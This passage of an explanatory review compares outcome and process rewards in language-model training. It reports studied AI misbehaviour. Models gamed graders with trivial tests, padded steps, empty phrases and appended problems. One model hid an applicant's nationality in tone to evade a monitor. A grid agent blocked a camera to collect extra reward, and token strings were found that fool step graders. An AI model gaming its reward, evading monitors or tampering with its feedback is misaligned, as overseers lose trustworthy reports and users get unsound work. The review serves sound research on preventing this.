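Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also compared Qwen3-8B, a language model from Alibaba, with the same model before post-training. They sampled 64 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. Post-training improved the likelihood quantile over much of its range, but the quantile was zero for both versions on the hardest problems. The comparison covers all of Qwen3-8B's post-training, so it does not isolate the effect of outcome rewards. An estimate from 64 samples also cannot distinguish an impossible problem from a merely hard one, because a model with a 1% chance of success fails all 64 attempts slightly more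 than half the time.

Assuming a single correct response makes the barrier look higher than it is in practice. A mathematics problem usually has many valid solutions, worded in different ways, and an answer checker accepts all of them, along with some that reach the right answer by luck. Assuming an accurate step reward makes step rewards look easier to use than they are, because it removes their main practical difficulty. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave learning such a reward efficiently to future work.

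### The learning algorithm also matters

The same outcome reward can work with one learning algorithm and fail with another. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a very small language model to find paths through a network of 100 nodes. Given a start and a target, the model had to list the nodes on a valid path between them. The researchers trained it first on example paths for about a fifth of the reachable pairs, then with reinforcement learning.

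Policy gradient with an outcome reward reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs. In this setting, it is equivalent to imitating the model's own correct paths, which works because the starting model already finds some. But the model's answers became less and less varied until it produced only one path for each pair, and its accuracy on new pairs then declined.

*Q-learning* instead treats the model's score for each possible next node as an estimate of future reward. Training moves the score of a step towards the immediate reward plus the best score available at the next node. With an outcome reward, accuracy fell to nearly zero. Wang and colleagues prove that if training settles under these conditions, every possible next node other than the target has the same score, so the scores contain no information about the network.

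This happens because the outcome reward depends on whether the whole path was valid, but the scores depend only on the current node and the target. If the model makes an illegal jump between two unconnected nodes, the best score at the new node is the same as if it had made a legal move there.

The process reward charges for the jump immediately. It gives 1 for reaching the target and subtracts 1 for any move between unconnected nodes. The scores then settle at values that describe the network:

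| Possible next node (other than the target) | Final score |
|---|---|
| Connected to the current node, and the target is reachable from it | 1 |
| Only one of these conditions holds | 0 |
| Neither condition holds | −1 |

With this reward, Q-learning matched policy gradient on the training pairs and did clearly better on new ones. It also kept more variety, because all good next nodes end up with the same score. The comparisons with policy gradient change both the algorithm and the reward, so they do not show how much of the advantage comes from the process reward. The collapse occurred with Q-learning, which developers rarely use for language models, so it does not imply that GRPO would fail in the same way.

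### How the results fit together

The results can look contradictory because they count different things. Jia and colleagues count the recorded attempts an algorithm needs to learn what the reward is, while Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu count the tries needed to find a response that earns it. In the eight-step example, the guesser knows from the start that the outcome reward is 1 for the right combination and 0 for anything else, but still needs 100 million tries on average to find that combination.

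*The Critical Horizon* adds the problem of judging early steps even after successes have appeared. Its analysis does not conflict with the theorem for recorded attempts either, because it concerns tasks where coverage itself becomes exponentially worse with length. Taken together, the results lead to these predictions:

| Task | Successes at the start | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Short and easy | common | Outcome rewards are enough, and step rewards add little |
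| Short and hard | very rare | Outcome rewards give almost no signal; accurate step rewards help if each right step has a fair chance |
| Long, with very reliable steps | fairly common | Outcome rewards work, but give weak evidence about early steps if mistakes can be repaired; a few checkpoints may be enough |
| Long, with unreliable steps | almost none | Outcome rewards are impractical without a better starting model; frequent, accurate checks are needed |

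Step rewards save the most attempts when a task's difficulty is spread over many steps, and they help much less when it is concentrated in one. Suppose that seven of the eight steps each have a 90% chance of success and the last has a one-in-a-million chance. Checking only the result takes about 2.1 million attempts per success, and checking every step still takes about a million. If the difficulty lies in one key idea, the model needs a better chance of producing that idea, and imitating worked solutions may help more than rewarding each step.

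The mathematics experiments match the predictions for easier tasks. Cheng and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models could already solve a fair share of the MATH problems, and the choice of reward made little difference. DeepSeek's model also succeeded on AIME problems often enough at the start to improve greatly with rewards based mainly on checking results.

The evidence on harder problems is less clear. The theory predicts that step rewards help most on these problems, but the small differences Cheng and colleagues found on AIME mostly favoured the outcome reward. This could be due to chance. It could also be because the theory assumes accurate step scores, while existing graders are much weaker on hard problems, which may make step rewards least reliable there.

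None of these theoretical papers includes an experiment that trains a full-sized language model on tasks of different lengths while keeping per-step accuracy and grader quality fixed. Such an experiment would show whether length matters in itself or mainly because it makes complete successes rare.

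## Tasks where a correct final answer does not show that the work is sound

Outcome rewards can fail on long or difficult tasks because correct results are too rare. They can also fail when correct results are common but are weak evidence that the work is sound. Proofs are the clearest case, because the purpose of a proof is to give the reasoning. Since 2025, researchers have used graders that examine the reasoning to train models to write proofs, and this training has often improved the soundness of the steps more than the correctness of the answers.

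Process rewards may also be safer, because a model gains nothing from tampering with later measurements if a grader judges each action on its own merits. This holds only if the training algorithm does not credit early actions with later rewards. The main drawback of this approach is that the model learns only methods that its overseers can recognise as good.

### When an outcome check is incomplete

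The easiest way to reach a correct answer without sound work is to guess. Suppose a policy reasons soundly in 20% of its attempts at yes-or-no questions and guesses in the rest. It is right 60% of the time, and two thirds of its correct answers are guesses. If each question had 100 equally likely answers, only about 4% of its correct answers would be guesses. Checking the answer is more informative when there are many possible answers, although work with errors that cancel out can still pass, as in the lucky marble trace.

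*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports separate judgements of each step in 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B. In solutions with a correct answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and an outcome reward would have reinforced them. It would also have penalised the correct steps in solutions with a wrong answer, which made up 49.9% of the steps in those solutions.

Some tasks have no short answer to check. Every attempt to prove a given theorem ends with the same statement, so a program that compared only the last lines would pass them all. When a model teaches or cites sources, there may be a short answer to check, but the user also needs the explanation or the evidence.

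In other tasks, observing the outcome takes too long or too many resources. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, Ought, 2022) gives long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research as examples. People already trust some work of this kind because of how it was done. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan well, even though they had no series of similar launches to learn from. The paper proposes splitting long tasks into short ones that people can demonstrate and judge. For example, a system could find out whether iron supplements help someone by searching for studies, checking the population and risk of bias in each, and combining those that pass.

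### A trained verifier for proofs

By late 2025, models trained on final answers had nearly reached the maximum score on competitions such as the AIME. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that such models still often wrote invalid proofs and accepted proofs with obvious flaws. The DeepSeek researchers therefore trained a verifier to judge proofs, then used it to train a generator to write them.

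Researchers began with 17,503 competition problems that ask for a proof. A language model wrote candidate proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap scored 0.

The verifier is a language model that lists the flaws it finds in a proof and then gives a score. If *s* is the mathematicians' score and *s*′ is the verifier's, the verifier's reward is

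$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

as long as its output has the required format. This is itself an outcome reward, and it has the same weakness as an answer check. A verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while listing flaws that don't exist.

To prevent this, mathematicians also scored the verifier's written analyses, and the researchers used those scores to train a *meta-verifier*. It checks whether the flaws the verifier lists are real and whether they justify the score it gave the proof. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the proof scores less accurate. However, the meta-verifier produced these quality figures and also supplied part of the reward, so they may overstate the improvement.

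The generator writes a proof and then an assessment of its own proof. Its reward is

$$R = 0.76\, s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\, m$$

where *s* is now the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ is the generator's own score, and *m* is the meta-verification score for the self-assessment. Badly formatted output earns nothing. The formula gives these rewards in some typical cases:

| Proof | Self-assessment | Reward |
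|---|---|---|
| Rigorous (*s* = 1) | accurate (*s*′ = 1, *m* = 1) | 1.00 |
| Minor errors (*s* = 0.5) | accurate (*s*′ = 0.5, *m* = 1) | 0.62 |
| Minor errors (*s* = 0.5) | claims to be rigorous (*s*′ = 1) | 0.38 to 0.50 |
| Fatal error (*s* = 0) | accurate (*s*′ = 0, *m* = 1) | 0.24 |
| Fatal error (*s* = 0) | claims to be rigorous (*s*′ = 1) | 0 |

Shao and colleagues added the self-assessment because the generator tended to rate its own proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find errors. The generator always gets a higher reward for reporting a flaw than for not reporting it, and the highest reward for fixing it.

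DeepSeekMath-V2's reward is a process reward in that it depends on the reasoning, but like an outcome reward, it is a single score given after the whole response. A proof with nine sound steps and a fatal error in the tenth scores 0, and GRPO, the training algorithm, cannot use that score to identify which step failed. The written analysis does locate the error, and the generator can use it to revise the proof.

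As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. The researchers automated the labelling by running the verifier many times on each new proof and using the meta-verification step to check the flaws it reported. A proof received the lowest score from any run if meta-verification confirmed enough of the analyses that gave that score, and it received a score of 1 if no run found a genuine flaw. The researchers sent unclear cases to experts or left them out. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

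The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's scores.

The scores depend on a large search at test time. For each problem the model started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. The scores show that a trained verifier can support excellent proof writing, but Shao and colleagues did not train a comparable model on final answers alone, so we can't tell how much of the result is due to the reward.

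### Step-by-step feedback from Lean

A formal checker removes doubt about whether the grader is right. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. These proofs consist of commands called tactics, and Lean reports which ones produce errors. If Lean accepts the whole proof, every step is valid, so nothing like the lucky marble trace can occur. The formal statement may still differ from the theorem someone meant to prove.

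Tactic rewards in Lean therefore cannot make accepted proofs any sounder. They can only help the model learn from failed ones. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, tested how much this helps. Their method turns Lean's feedback into scores as follows:

- If the whole proof passes, every tactic scores 1.
- If the proof fails, each tactic before the first error scores −0.05.
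- The first tactic with an error and all later ones score −0.1, because the later ones build on an invalid beginning.

The algorithm subtracts the group's average success rate from each score and adds the result to GRPO's usual outcome advantage, but only at the first token of each tactic. That token normally names the tactic and so determines how the proof continues.

Suppose that two of eight attempts at a theorem pass. The average success rate is 0.25, and the advantages are:

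| Tactic | Outcome advantage | Tactic advantage | Total at the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a successful proof | +1.73 | +0.75 | +2.48 |
| Before the first error in a failed proof | −0.58 | −0.30 | −0.88 |
| At or after the first error | −0.58 | −0.35 | −0.93 |

The method still penalises sound tactics in failed proofs, but slightly less than faulty ones. This difference matters most when all eight attempts fail, because the outcome advantage is then 0 for every attempt. The tactic advantage is −0.05 for sound tactics and −0.1 for faulty ones, so the faulty tactics lose more probability.

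Kim and Yun trained STP-Lean, a 7-billion-parameter prover, on 10,000 examples and compared four versions on two benchmarks. MiniF2F includes competition problems, and ProofNet covers undergraduate mathematics. The figures are the shares of theorems that each version proved within 64 attempts:

| Reward | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Whole-proof check | 57.9% | 19.0% |
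| Tactic scores only | 56.8% | 17.9% |
| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% |

Adding tactic scores to the whole-proof check gained 1.3 points on MiniF2F and nothing on ProofNet. With a second prover, from DeepSeek, the gains were 0.4 and 0.9 points respectively. These gains are small, and some are within the variation between runs. The details of the method matter about as much as having tactic scores at all. When Kim and Yun spread each tactic's advantage over all its tokens instead of applying it only to the first, STP-Lean's result on MiniF2F fell from 59.2% to 57.8%.

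Step rewards should add little when the outcome check already catches unsound work, so a small gain on such a task does not show that they are of little use on tasks where unsound work can pass.

### Checking logic in ordinary language

In logic puzzles written in ordinary language, a model can often pick the right answer from a short list without a valid argument. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) trains models on ProverQA, a set of such puzzles, with a method called PROOF-R1. Each premise is given in both ordinary language and formal logic. At every step, the model must state its conclusion, the earlier statements it relies on and the rule of logic it applies.

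A program called a solver then checks whether the conclusion follows. It assumes that the named statements are true and the conclusion is false, and looks for a contradiction. In an example adapted from Zhang and colleagues, all managers and all engineers have access to a system, and Alex is an engineer but not a manager. A model might output the step "Alex is not a manager, so Alex lacks access." The solver rejects this step because it finds no contradiction in assuming that all managers have access and that Alex, who is not a manager, also has access. It accepts the step from "Alex is an engineer" to "Alex has access" because Alex lacking access would contradict the premise that all engineers have it.

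Later steps can rely only on the original premises and on conclusions that have passed. The score for a step depends on how far it gets through the checks:

| Result of the checks | Score |
|---|---|
| The step lacks the required format | 0 |
| The conclusion does not follow | 0.1 |
| The conclusion follows, but the step misuses its rule or makes no real progress | 0.3 |
| The step passes every check | 1 |

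Some rules are harder to apply than others, so the algorithm compares each score with the recent average for the same rule. It also rewards the steps that support a correct final answer. To find them, it traces the named dependencies back from the answer. Any step outside that chain, even a valid one, gets no credit or blame for the outcome.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, PROOF-R1 was 3.2 points more accurate than the best alternative, and 10.8 points better on a measure of how much of the reasoning passes the format, logic and rule checks. The alternatives included GRPO with an outcome reward. An experiment with Qwen3-8B on the harder puzzles shows the contrast between answers and reasoning more clearly:

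| Version of PROOF-R1 | Correct answers | Reasoning that passes the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92.6% | 90.2% |
| Without step scores | 90.3% | 57.7% |
| Without tracing support for the answer | 89.6% | 85.7% |

Removing the step scores lowered answer accuracy by about 2 points and verified reasoning by more than 32 points, so checking only the answers would barely have shown the difference.

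Zhang and colleagues also compared the changes the two rewards would make to the parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The angle between these changes was about 97° in the early layers and 127° in the last one. An angle above 90° means a small update for one reward alone works slightly against the other. So training this model for correct answers didn't automatically train it to produce valid steps, and could even make its steps less valid.

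The better reasoning carried over to other logic benchmarks. On ProofWriter, which was not used in training, the share of reasoning that passed the checks rose from 51.8% to 85.5%. But all these puzzles have clear premises. Everyday arguments depend on ambiguous words and unstated background knowledge, which someone would have to translate into formal logic before a solver could check the arguments.

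### The argument about tampering

Work can also be unsound because the system takes unwanted actions that improve the measured result, such as when an assistant manipulates its users to get higher satisfaction ratings. In a more extreme case, a system could take control of the process that produces its feedback.

Uesato and colleagues argue that judging each action separately removes the incentive to tamper with the outcome measure, because an action's later effects no longer raise its reward, though it does not directly prevent tampering. The alternative is to keep improving the outcome measure whenever someone notices tampering, but this does not address the cases nobody notices, and a gradual shift in users' preferences would be especially hard to measure.

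Stuhlmüller and Byun make a similar argument about AI systems in general. An outcome measure usually captures whether things seem good, which can differ from whether they are good. As systems become more capable, corrupting a sensor or an institution may become the easiest way to raise the measure. They expect a system to be safer if people understand the role of each part and train each part to perform its role well.

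But scoring individual steps does not achieve this on its own. Reinforcement learning normally credits an action with all the rewards that come after it, so an early action can still pay off by making later steps easier to score well on. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, show this in experiments and propose a remedy. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training chooses the action *a* in situation *s*_t that maximises

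$$r(s_t, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=t+1}^{T} r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

while MONA maximises only

$$r^{I}(s_t, a) + r^{A}(s_t, a)$$

Here *r*^I is the immediate reward, and *r*^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only with plans the overseer expects to work. Farquhar and colleagues prove that ordinary training gives the model an incentive to use each action to influence all later states and rewards, while MONA limits this incentive to the current state and its rewards.

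The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. This rules out step scores from rollouts, which rate a step by whether it later leads to success. By contrast, when Uesato and colleagues trained a model against their PRM, they treated each step as a separate episode, so no step received reward from later ones.

### Experiments with MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

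The first setting was programming. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, wrote ten tests for a problem and then code to pass them. A judge scored the tests for being valid and correct, but ignored whether they covered the problem well. The test score had a tenth of the weight of the code score. Some invented numbers show the incentive:

| Tests the model writes | Test reward | Code reward | Ordinary credit for writing the tests | MONA credit |
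|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Correct but trivial | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

After about 500 updates, the model under ordinary training had learned to write trivial tests. When asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Its measured reward was higher than the MONA model's, but its code did worse on separate high-quality tests.

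In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

The model under ordinary training scored higher than is possible without using nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. When the researchers changed only an applicant's nationality, from Welsh to English, the model's summary described the same finances more negatively. Such changes sharply reduced the ordinary model's reward but made little difference to the MONA model's.

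The experiment shows that a monitor can miss a multi-step strategy, but the monitor's penalty probably did not cause the model to hide its message. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still conveyed nationality through tone.

The third setting was a small grid where an agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score with both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the published data and found that ordinary training led to this behaviour 91.5% of the time. With MONA, the rate was 0%, and the agent did the intended task 99.9% of the time. When Farquhar and colleagues started MONA from an agent that always blocked the camera, the agent stopped doing so. MONA therefore changed what the agent gained from blocking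 the camera, as well as how likely the agent was to discover the trick.

These results depend on good approval scores. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decisions of a second, fixed model that read the summary. The hidden message returned, because the summary's tone could influence that model's decisions too. In the grid setting, the approval came from a perfect solution to the intended task, which no real overseer has.

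Heath replaced that ideal approval with a trained classifier. The agent never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent with so little ability has few opportunities to cheat. It is still unknown whether learned approval can be both safe and effective.

### What overseers can recognise

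Process rewards require someone who knows what good work looks like. In specialised fields such as chip layout, Uesato and colleagues think that process feedback can compete with outcome feedback only if people learn to understand the work better, through training, expert help or tools, including AI.

Overseers may also rate a good method poorly because it is unfamiliar. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it beforehand. In Go this would be only a disadvantage, since the rules define winning exactly. When the measure of success has flaws, a strategy that nobody understands may be brilliant or may exploit one of those flaws.

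However, MONA need not limit a model to human performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval scores accurately predict how well an expert would do after each possible action, the resulting policy is at least as good as the expert. Such scores are Q-values, which can mislead an algorithm that adds them up over a trace. MONA avoids this problem by using only one at a time.

Formal checkers handle unfamiliar ideas better, but not perfectly. Lean accepts any valid tactic, however unusual, but PROOF-R1 gives a score of only 0.3 to a step whose conclusion follows but doesn't fit the rule the step cites, so it favours arguments that fit its list of rules.

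Competition also pushes developers toward rewarding outcomes, because a developer who judges only the process may have to accept lower scores. Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledge that training a whole system on a single measure will almost always improve that measure, even if the system's parts no longer make sense separately. Computer vision and language processing both moved from structured systems to this kind of training because it worked better. Farquhar and colleagues, who proposed MONA, advised against using it for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first.

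MONA also does not prevent tricks that need only one step. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. A model could also persuade an overseer that a bad action is good, because the overseer's approval is part of the model's immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than overseers can judge accurately, but this becomes harder as models grow more capable. When the steps are written reasoning, rewarding how they look can make them a less reliable record of what the model is doing.

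## When the grader is wrong: exploiting step scores and answer checks

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the grader, without doing the task well. It happens easily with trained step graders. In published experiments, policies have padded their solutions with trivial steps, packed a whole solution into one step, or written a polite phrase and stopped. Answer checkers are harder to fool on problems with a known numerical answer, but policies also exploit them when the test can be passed without solving the task.

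### How a rare error takes over

A grader can rank finished answers well and still fail as a reward. Suppose 1% of a policy's attempts consist of an empty phrase, which the grader passes by mistake. The other 99% are genuine attempts. A fifth of the genuine attempts are correct, and the grader grades all the genuine attempts accurately. A random pick from the passing attempts would be correct 95% of the time.

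Now let the policy imitate the attempts that pass, and repeat the cycle. The phrase always passes and a genuine attempt passes one time in five, so each round multiplies the odds of the phrase by five. If genuine attempts don't improve, the phrase soon takes over:

| Rounds of training | Share of attempts that are the empty phrase |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 56% |
| 4 | 86% |
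| 5 | 97% |

The grader misjudges only the phrase, so these figures are also its error rate. The grader never changes. Ranking uses a fixed model and stays in the first row.

In real training, genuine attempts also improve, which slows the shift toward exploiting the grader. The danger is greatest on problems too hard for the policy, because genuine attempts at them receive almost no reward.

### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

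*DeepSeek-R1* lists PRMs among DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Third, a trained PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the whole process.

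DeepSeek still considered PRMs good at reranking answers and guiding a search. It mentions experiments but gives no figures for them and describes no pair of runs that differed only in the reward. It also cautioned that its failure does not prove the approach unworkable. The decision is therefore an informed judgment about the benefits and drawbacks at large scale, not the result of a controlled comparison.

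The first two reasons depend on the task and hardly apply to a Lean proof, which has clear steps that a program can check. The third applies to any trained grader, and DeepSeek avoided both ORMs and PRMs for reasoning tasks. It instead used an answer checker, plus an equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning between designated tags.

For general requests, which no program can check, DeepSeek did use trained reward models. It limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the score from the helpfulness model rose while results on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell. For its later proof-writing model, DeepSeek took on the extra work of retraining the verifier as the generator improved.

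### Padding a solution to collect more step scores

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed how summed step scores go wrong. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO, giving 5 points for a correct answer and up to 1 point from a PRM for every step.

The policy learned to write many short steps. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote headings such as "Establish formula" with no working beneath them, and the PRM scored these between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps were single words or emoji. Some of these scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but each still added to the total, which reached about 146.

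The PRM's training labels may explain its high scores for headings. Gao and colleagues labelled a step correct if at least one of eight continuations from it reached the right answer. A heading that adds nothing doesn't change each continuation's chance of success. If that chance is 20%, at least one of the eight succeeds 83% of the time, so the heading usually gets labelled correct.

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. *Clip* subtracts a threshold η from each step's score *p*_t and then replaces any positive result with zero:

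$$r_t = \min(p_t - \eta,\; 0)$$

No extra step can then raise the total. *Delta* subtracts the next step's score from each step's own score and ignores the PRM at the last step:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} p_t - p_{t+1} & \text{if } t < H-1 \\ p_t & \text{if } t = H-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } t = H \end{cases}$$

When the algorithm adds up the rewards from step *t* onward, the later step scores cancel and *p*_t is the only step score left. So the algorithm credits each step before the last with its own score and the final outcome, however many steps follow.

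Some invented scores show how these rules and the minimum respond to padding. The totals leave out the reward for the answer, and η is 0.8:

| Solution | Sum | Clip | Delta | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three sound steps at 0.9 | 2.70 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The same, plus five true but useless steps at 0.95 | 7.45 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The same three, plus five meaningless steps at 0.2 | 3.70 | −3.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
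| One empty phrase at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

Only the sum rewards padding, but in the last row the minimum scores the empty phrase higher than the sound solution, and Clip scores the two equally. Gao and colleagues always combined their repairs with an answer checker, which gives the empty phrase no reward.

Their results on MATH were:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90% |
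| Answer checker | 30.58% |
| Answer checker and ORM | 30.57% |
| Answer checker and summed PRM scores | 11.16% |
| Answer checker and PRM with Clip | 30.30% |
| Answer checker and PRM with Delta | 30.68% |
| Answer checker and PRM with both | 31.44% |

The figure for summed scores comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because performance got worse in later passes. Normalising the scores only delayed the decline. Accuracy was 29.66% after the second pass and 12.36% after the fifth. Penalising each step or adjusting for length did not reliably fix the problem either, since both could still favour padded solutions.

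Clip and Delta prevented a large loss but improved on the answer checker alone by less than a point. The combination also helped on nearly every measure across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The outcome reward model (ORM) added nothing, probably because it only estimates what the answer checker already determines.

### Exploits that shorten the work

Taking the minimum removes the reward for padding, but each extra step then risks lowering the reward. When Cheng and colleagues used only the minimum of the PRM's scores, reward hacking began at about update 270, compared with update 25 for the sum. The policy began to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Their PRM reads from left to right, so it can't take into account that nothing follows such a phrase, and the phrase contains no mistake as the opening of a solution.

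The baseline can also create an exploit. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted an average reward once for every step, solutions with more steps lost more reward, so the policy learned to write one very long step. Using a baseline for each token avoided this.

Rahman and colleagues found three more exploits while training against judges that write out their assessments:

| How the reward works | What the policy learned to do |
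|---|---|
| The judge gives a verdict on the whole response | Append an unrelated problem that it had already solved |
| 40% of the reward is the share of steps marked correct | Split simple operations into many tiny steps |
| Each step's score is divided by the number of steps | Put the whole solution into one step |

The first exploit caused the judge to assess the appended problem instead of the original one. Rewards reached the maximum while test accuracy fell to almost zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped the exploit by requiring exactly one answer with nothing after it. The judge's gains over an answer checker came from training with these format rules.

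The second exploit works even if the judge marks every step accurately. A solution with three correct steps and one wrong step gets 75% of its steps right. Splitting each correct step into four raises the share to 92%, although the mathematics is the same and the answer is still wrong.

Gadetsky and colleagues compared the exploits that different PRMs allowed. When they changed the reward model in one experiment, the trivial responses disappeared, but the policy began writing its full solution as one long step. They infer that the form of the exploit depends mainly on the pattern of labels in the PRM's training data. Changing those labels to remove one exploit may therefore introduce another.

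Longer responses are still a risk with newer policies. In *PAPO* (2026), a Qwen2.5-7B model trained only against a PRM solved 2.4% of the competition problems in OlympiadBench after 1,000 updates. On the harder problems in a small sample, its responses were two to three times longer and wandered off topic.

### Fluency and validity

A PRM could fail in these ways because it responds to the style of good reasoning instead of checking the logic. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested this by applying three kinds of pressure to publicly available PRMs. They used the last step's score for the Skywork family, which estimates the chance of eventual success, and the lowest step score for the Qwen PRM, which identifies the first error.

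They began by editing existing solutions and questions. A good grader should ignore a change of wording and lower its score sharply when the solution no longer fits the question. The average changes, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Edit | Qwen PRM (7B) | Skywork PRM (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
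| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Next, the researchers used the PRMs' gradients to search for strings of tokens that raise the scores of flawed solutions. The tokens were typically connecting words such as "Therefore" and formatting marks. On eight solutions not used in the search, a 100-token string raised the smallest Skywork PRM's average score from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork model's score rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and the Qwen PRM's fell slightly.

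In the third test, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on AIME problems, with a PRM's scores as the only reward. With the Qwen PRM, which had resisted the direct attack, the reward reached its maximum within 100 updates and accuracy dropped to zero. The policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." With the small Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%.

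Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to new problems, without changing the mathematics, to find out what the Skywork PRM had rewarded. Training had raised the average reward on these problems from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. Wording therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% is not evidence of better reasoning either, since accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero.

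Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluency and do not verify reasoning. That is too strong for the Qwen PRM, which reacted sharply to wrong numbers. Its problem in training was that it penalised errors without requiring progress. The policy was also so weak at AIME problems that it had little chance of earning reward by solving them. The experiment shows that training can find flaws that a direct attack misses, but not how quickly a stronger policy would find them.

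### How grading errors accumulate

Step grading also has a purely statistical weakness, because grading errors add up over a long trace just as a policy's own mistakes do. If errors are independent and each judgement is wrong with probability *e*, the chance that a grader judges all *n* steps correctly is (1 − *e*)^n:

| Steps in the trace | 1% error per step | 5% error per step | 11% error per step |
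|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 93% | 70% | 44% |
| 13 | 88% | 51% | 22% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | about 0.001% |

The first two lengths are close to the averages Zheng and colleagues report for two step-grading benchmarks, 7.1 and 13.4 steps. The last column matches a measured case, in which Rahman and colleagues labelled 788 steps by hand. A majority vote over 16 automatic checks agreed with the hand labels on 89% of steps, while a single check agreed on 76%. If errors were independent, a ten-step solution would be labelled entirely correctly 31% of the time at the first rate and 6% at the second. In practice, errors tend to cluster in difficult solutions, so the true figures are probably higher.

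The effect of grading errors on training depends on how the algorithm combines the step scores. If it uses the minimum or the product, a single false alarm gives a sound trace a low score. At a false-alarm rate of 5% per step, this happens to 99.4% of sound traces with 100 steps.

Averaging the step scores avoids this but hides real mistakes. Suppose the same grader also misses 5% of wrong steps. A sound 100-step trace then scores 0.95 on average, and a trace with one wrong step scores 0.941. Scores vary randomly between traces with a standard deviation of about 0.022, more than twice the 0.009 difference.

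An answer checker makes only one judgement per attempt, so its error rate does not compound in this way. Random grading errors mainly slow learning down, because they don't consistently favour any kind of text. Systematic errors do favour particular kinds of text, and grading more steps gives the policy more chances to exploit them.

### Answer checks have loopholes too

In their survey, Zheng and colleagues rate outcome graders as the most resistant to reward hacking because they rely on known answers. That reason applies to answer checkers on suitable tasks, but not to every grader that looks only at results. For example, a trained ORM can be fooled like any other trained model.

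A reward that doesn't rely on known answers can fail quickly. Rahman and colleagues tried rewarding each of 16 attempts for matching their most common answer. At first this worked about as well as a real answer check, but after 150 updates training collapsed because the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

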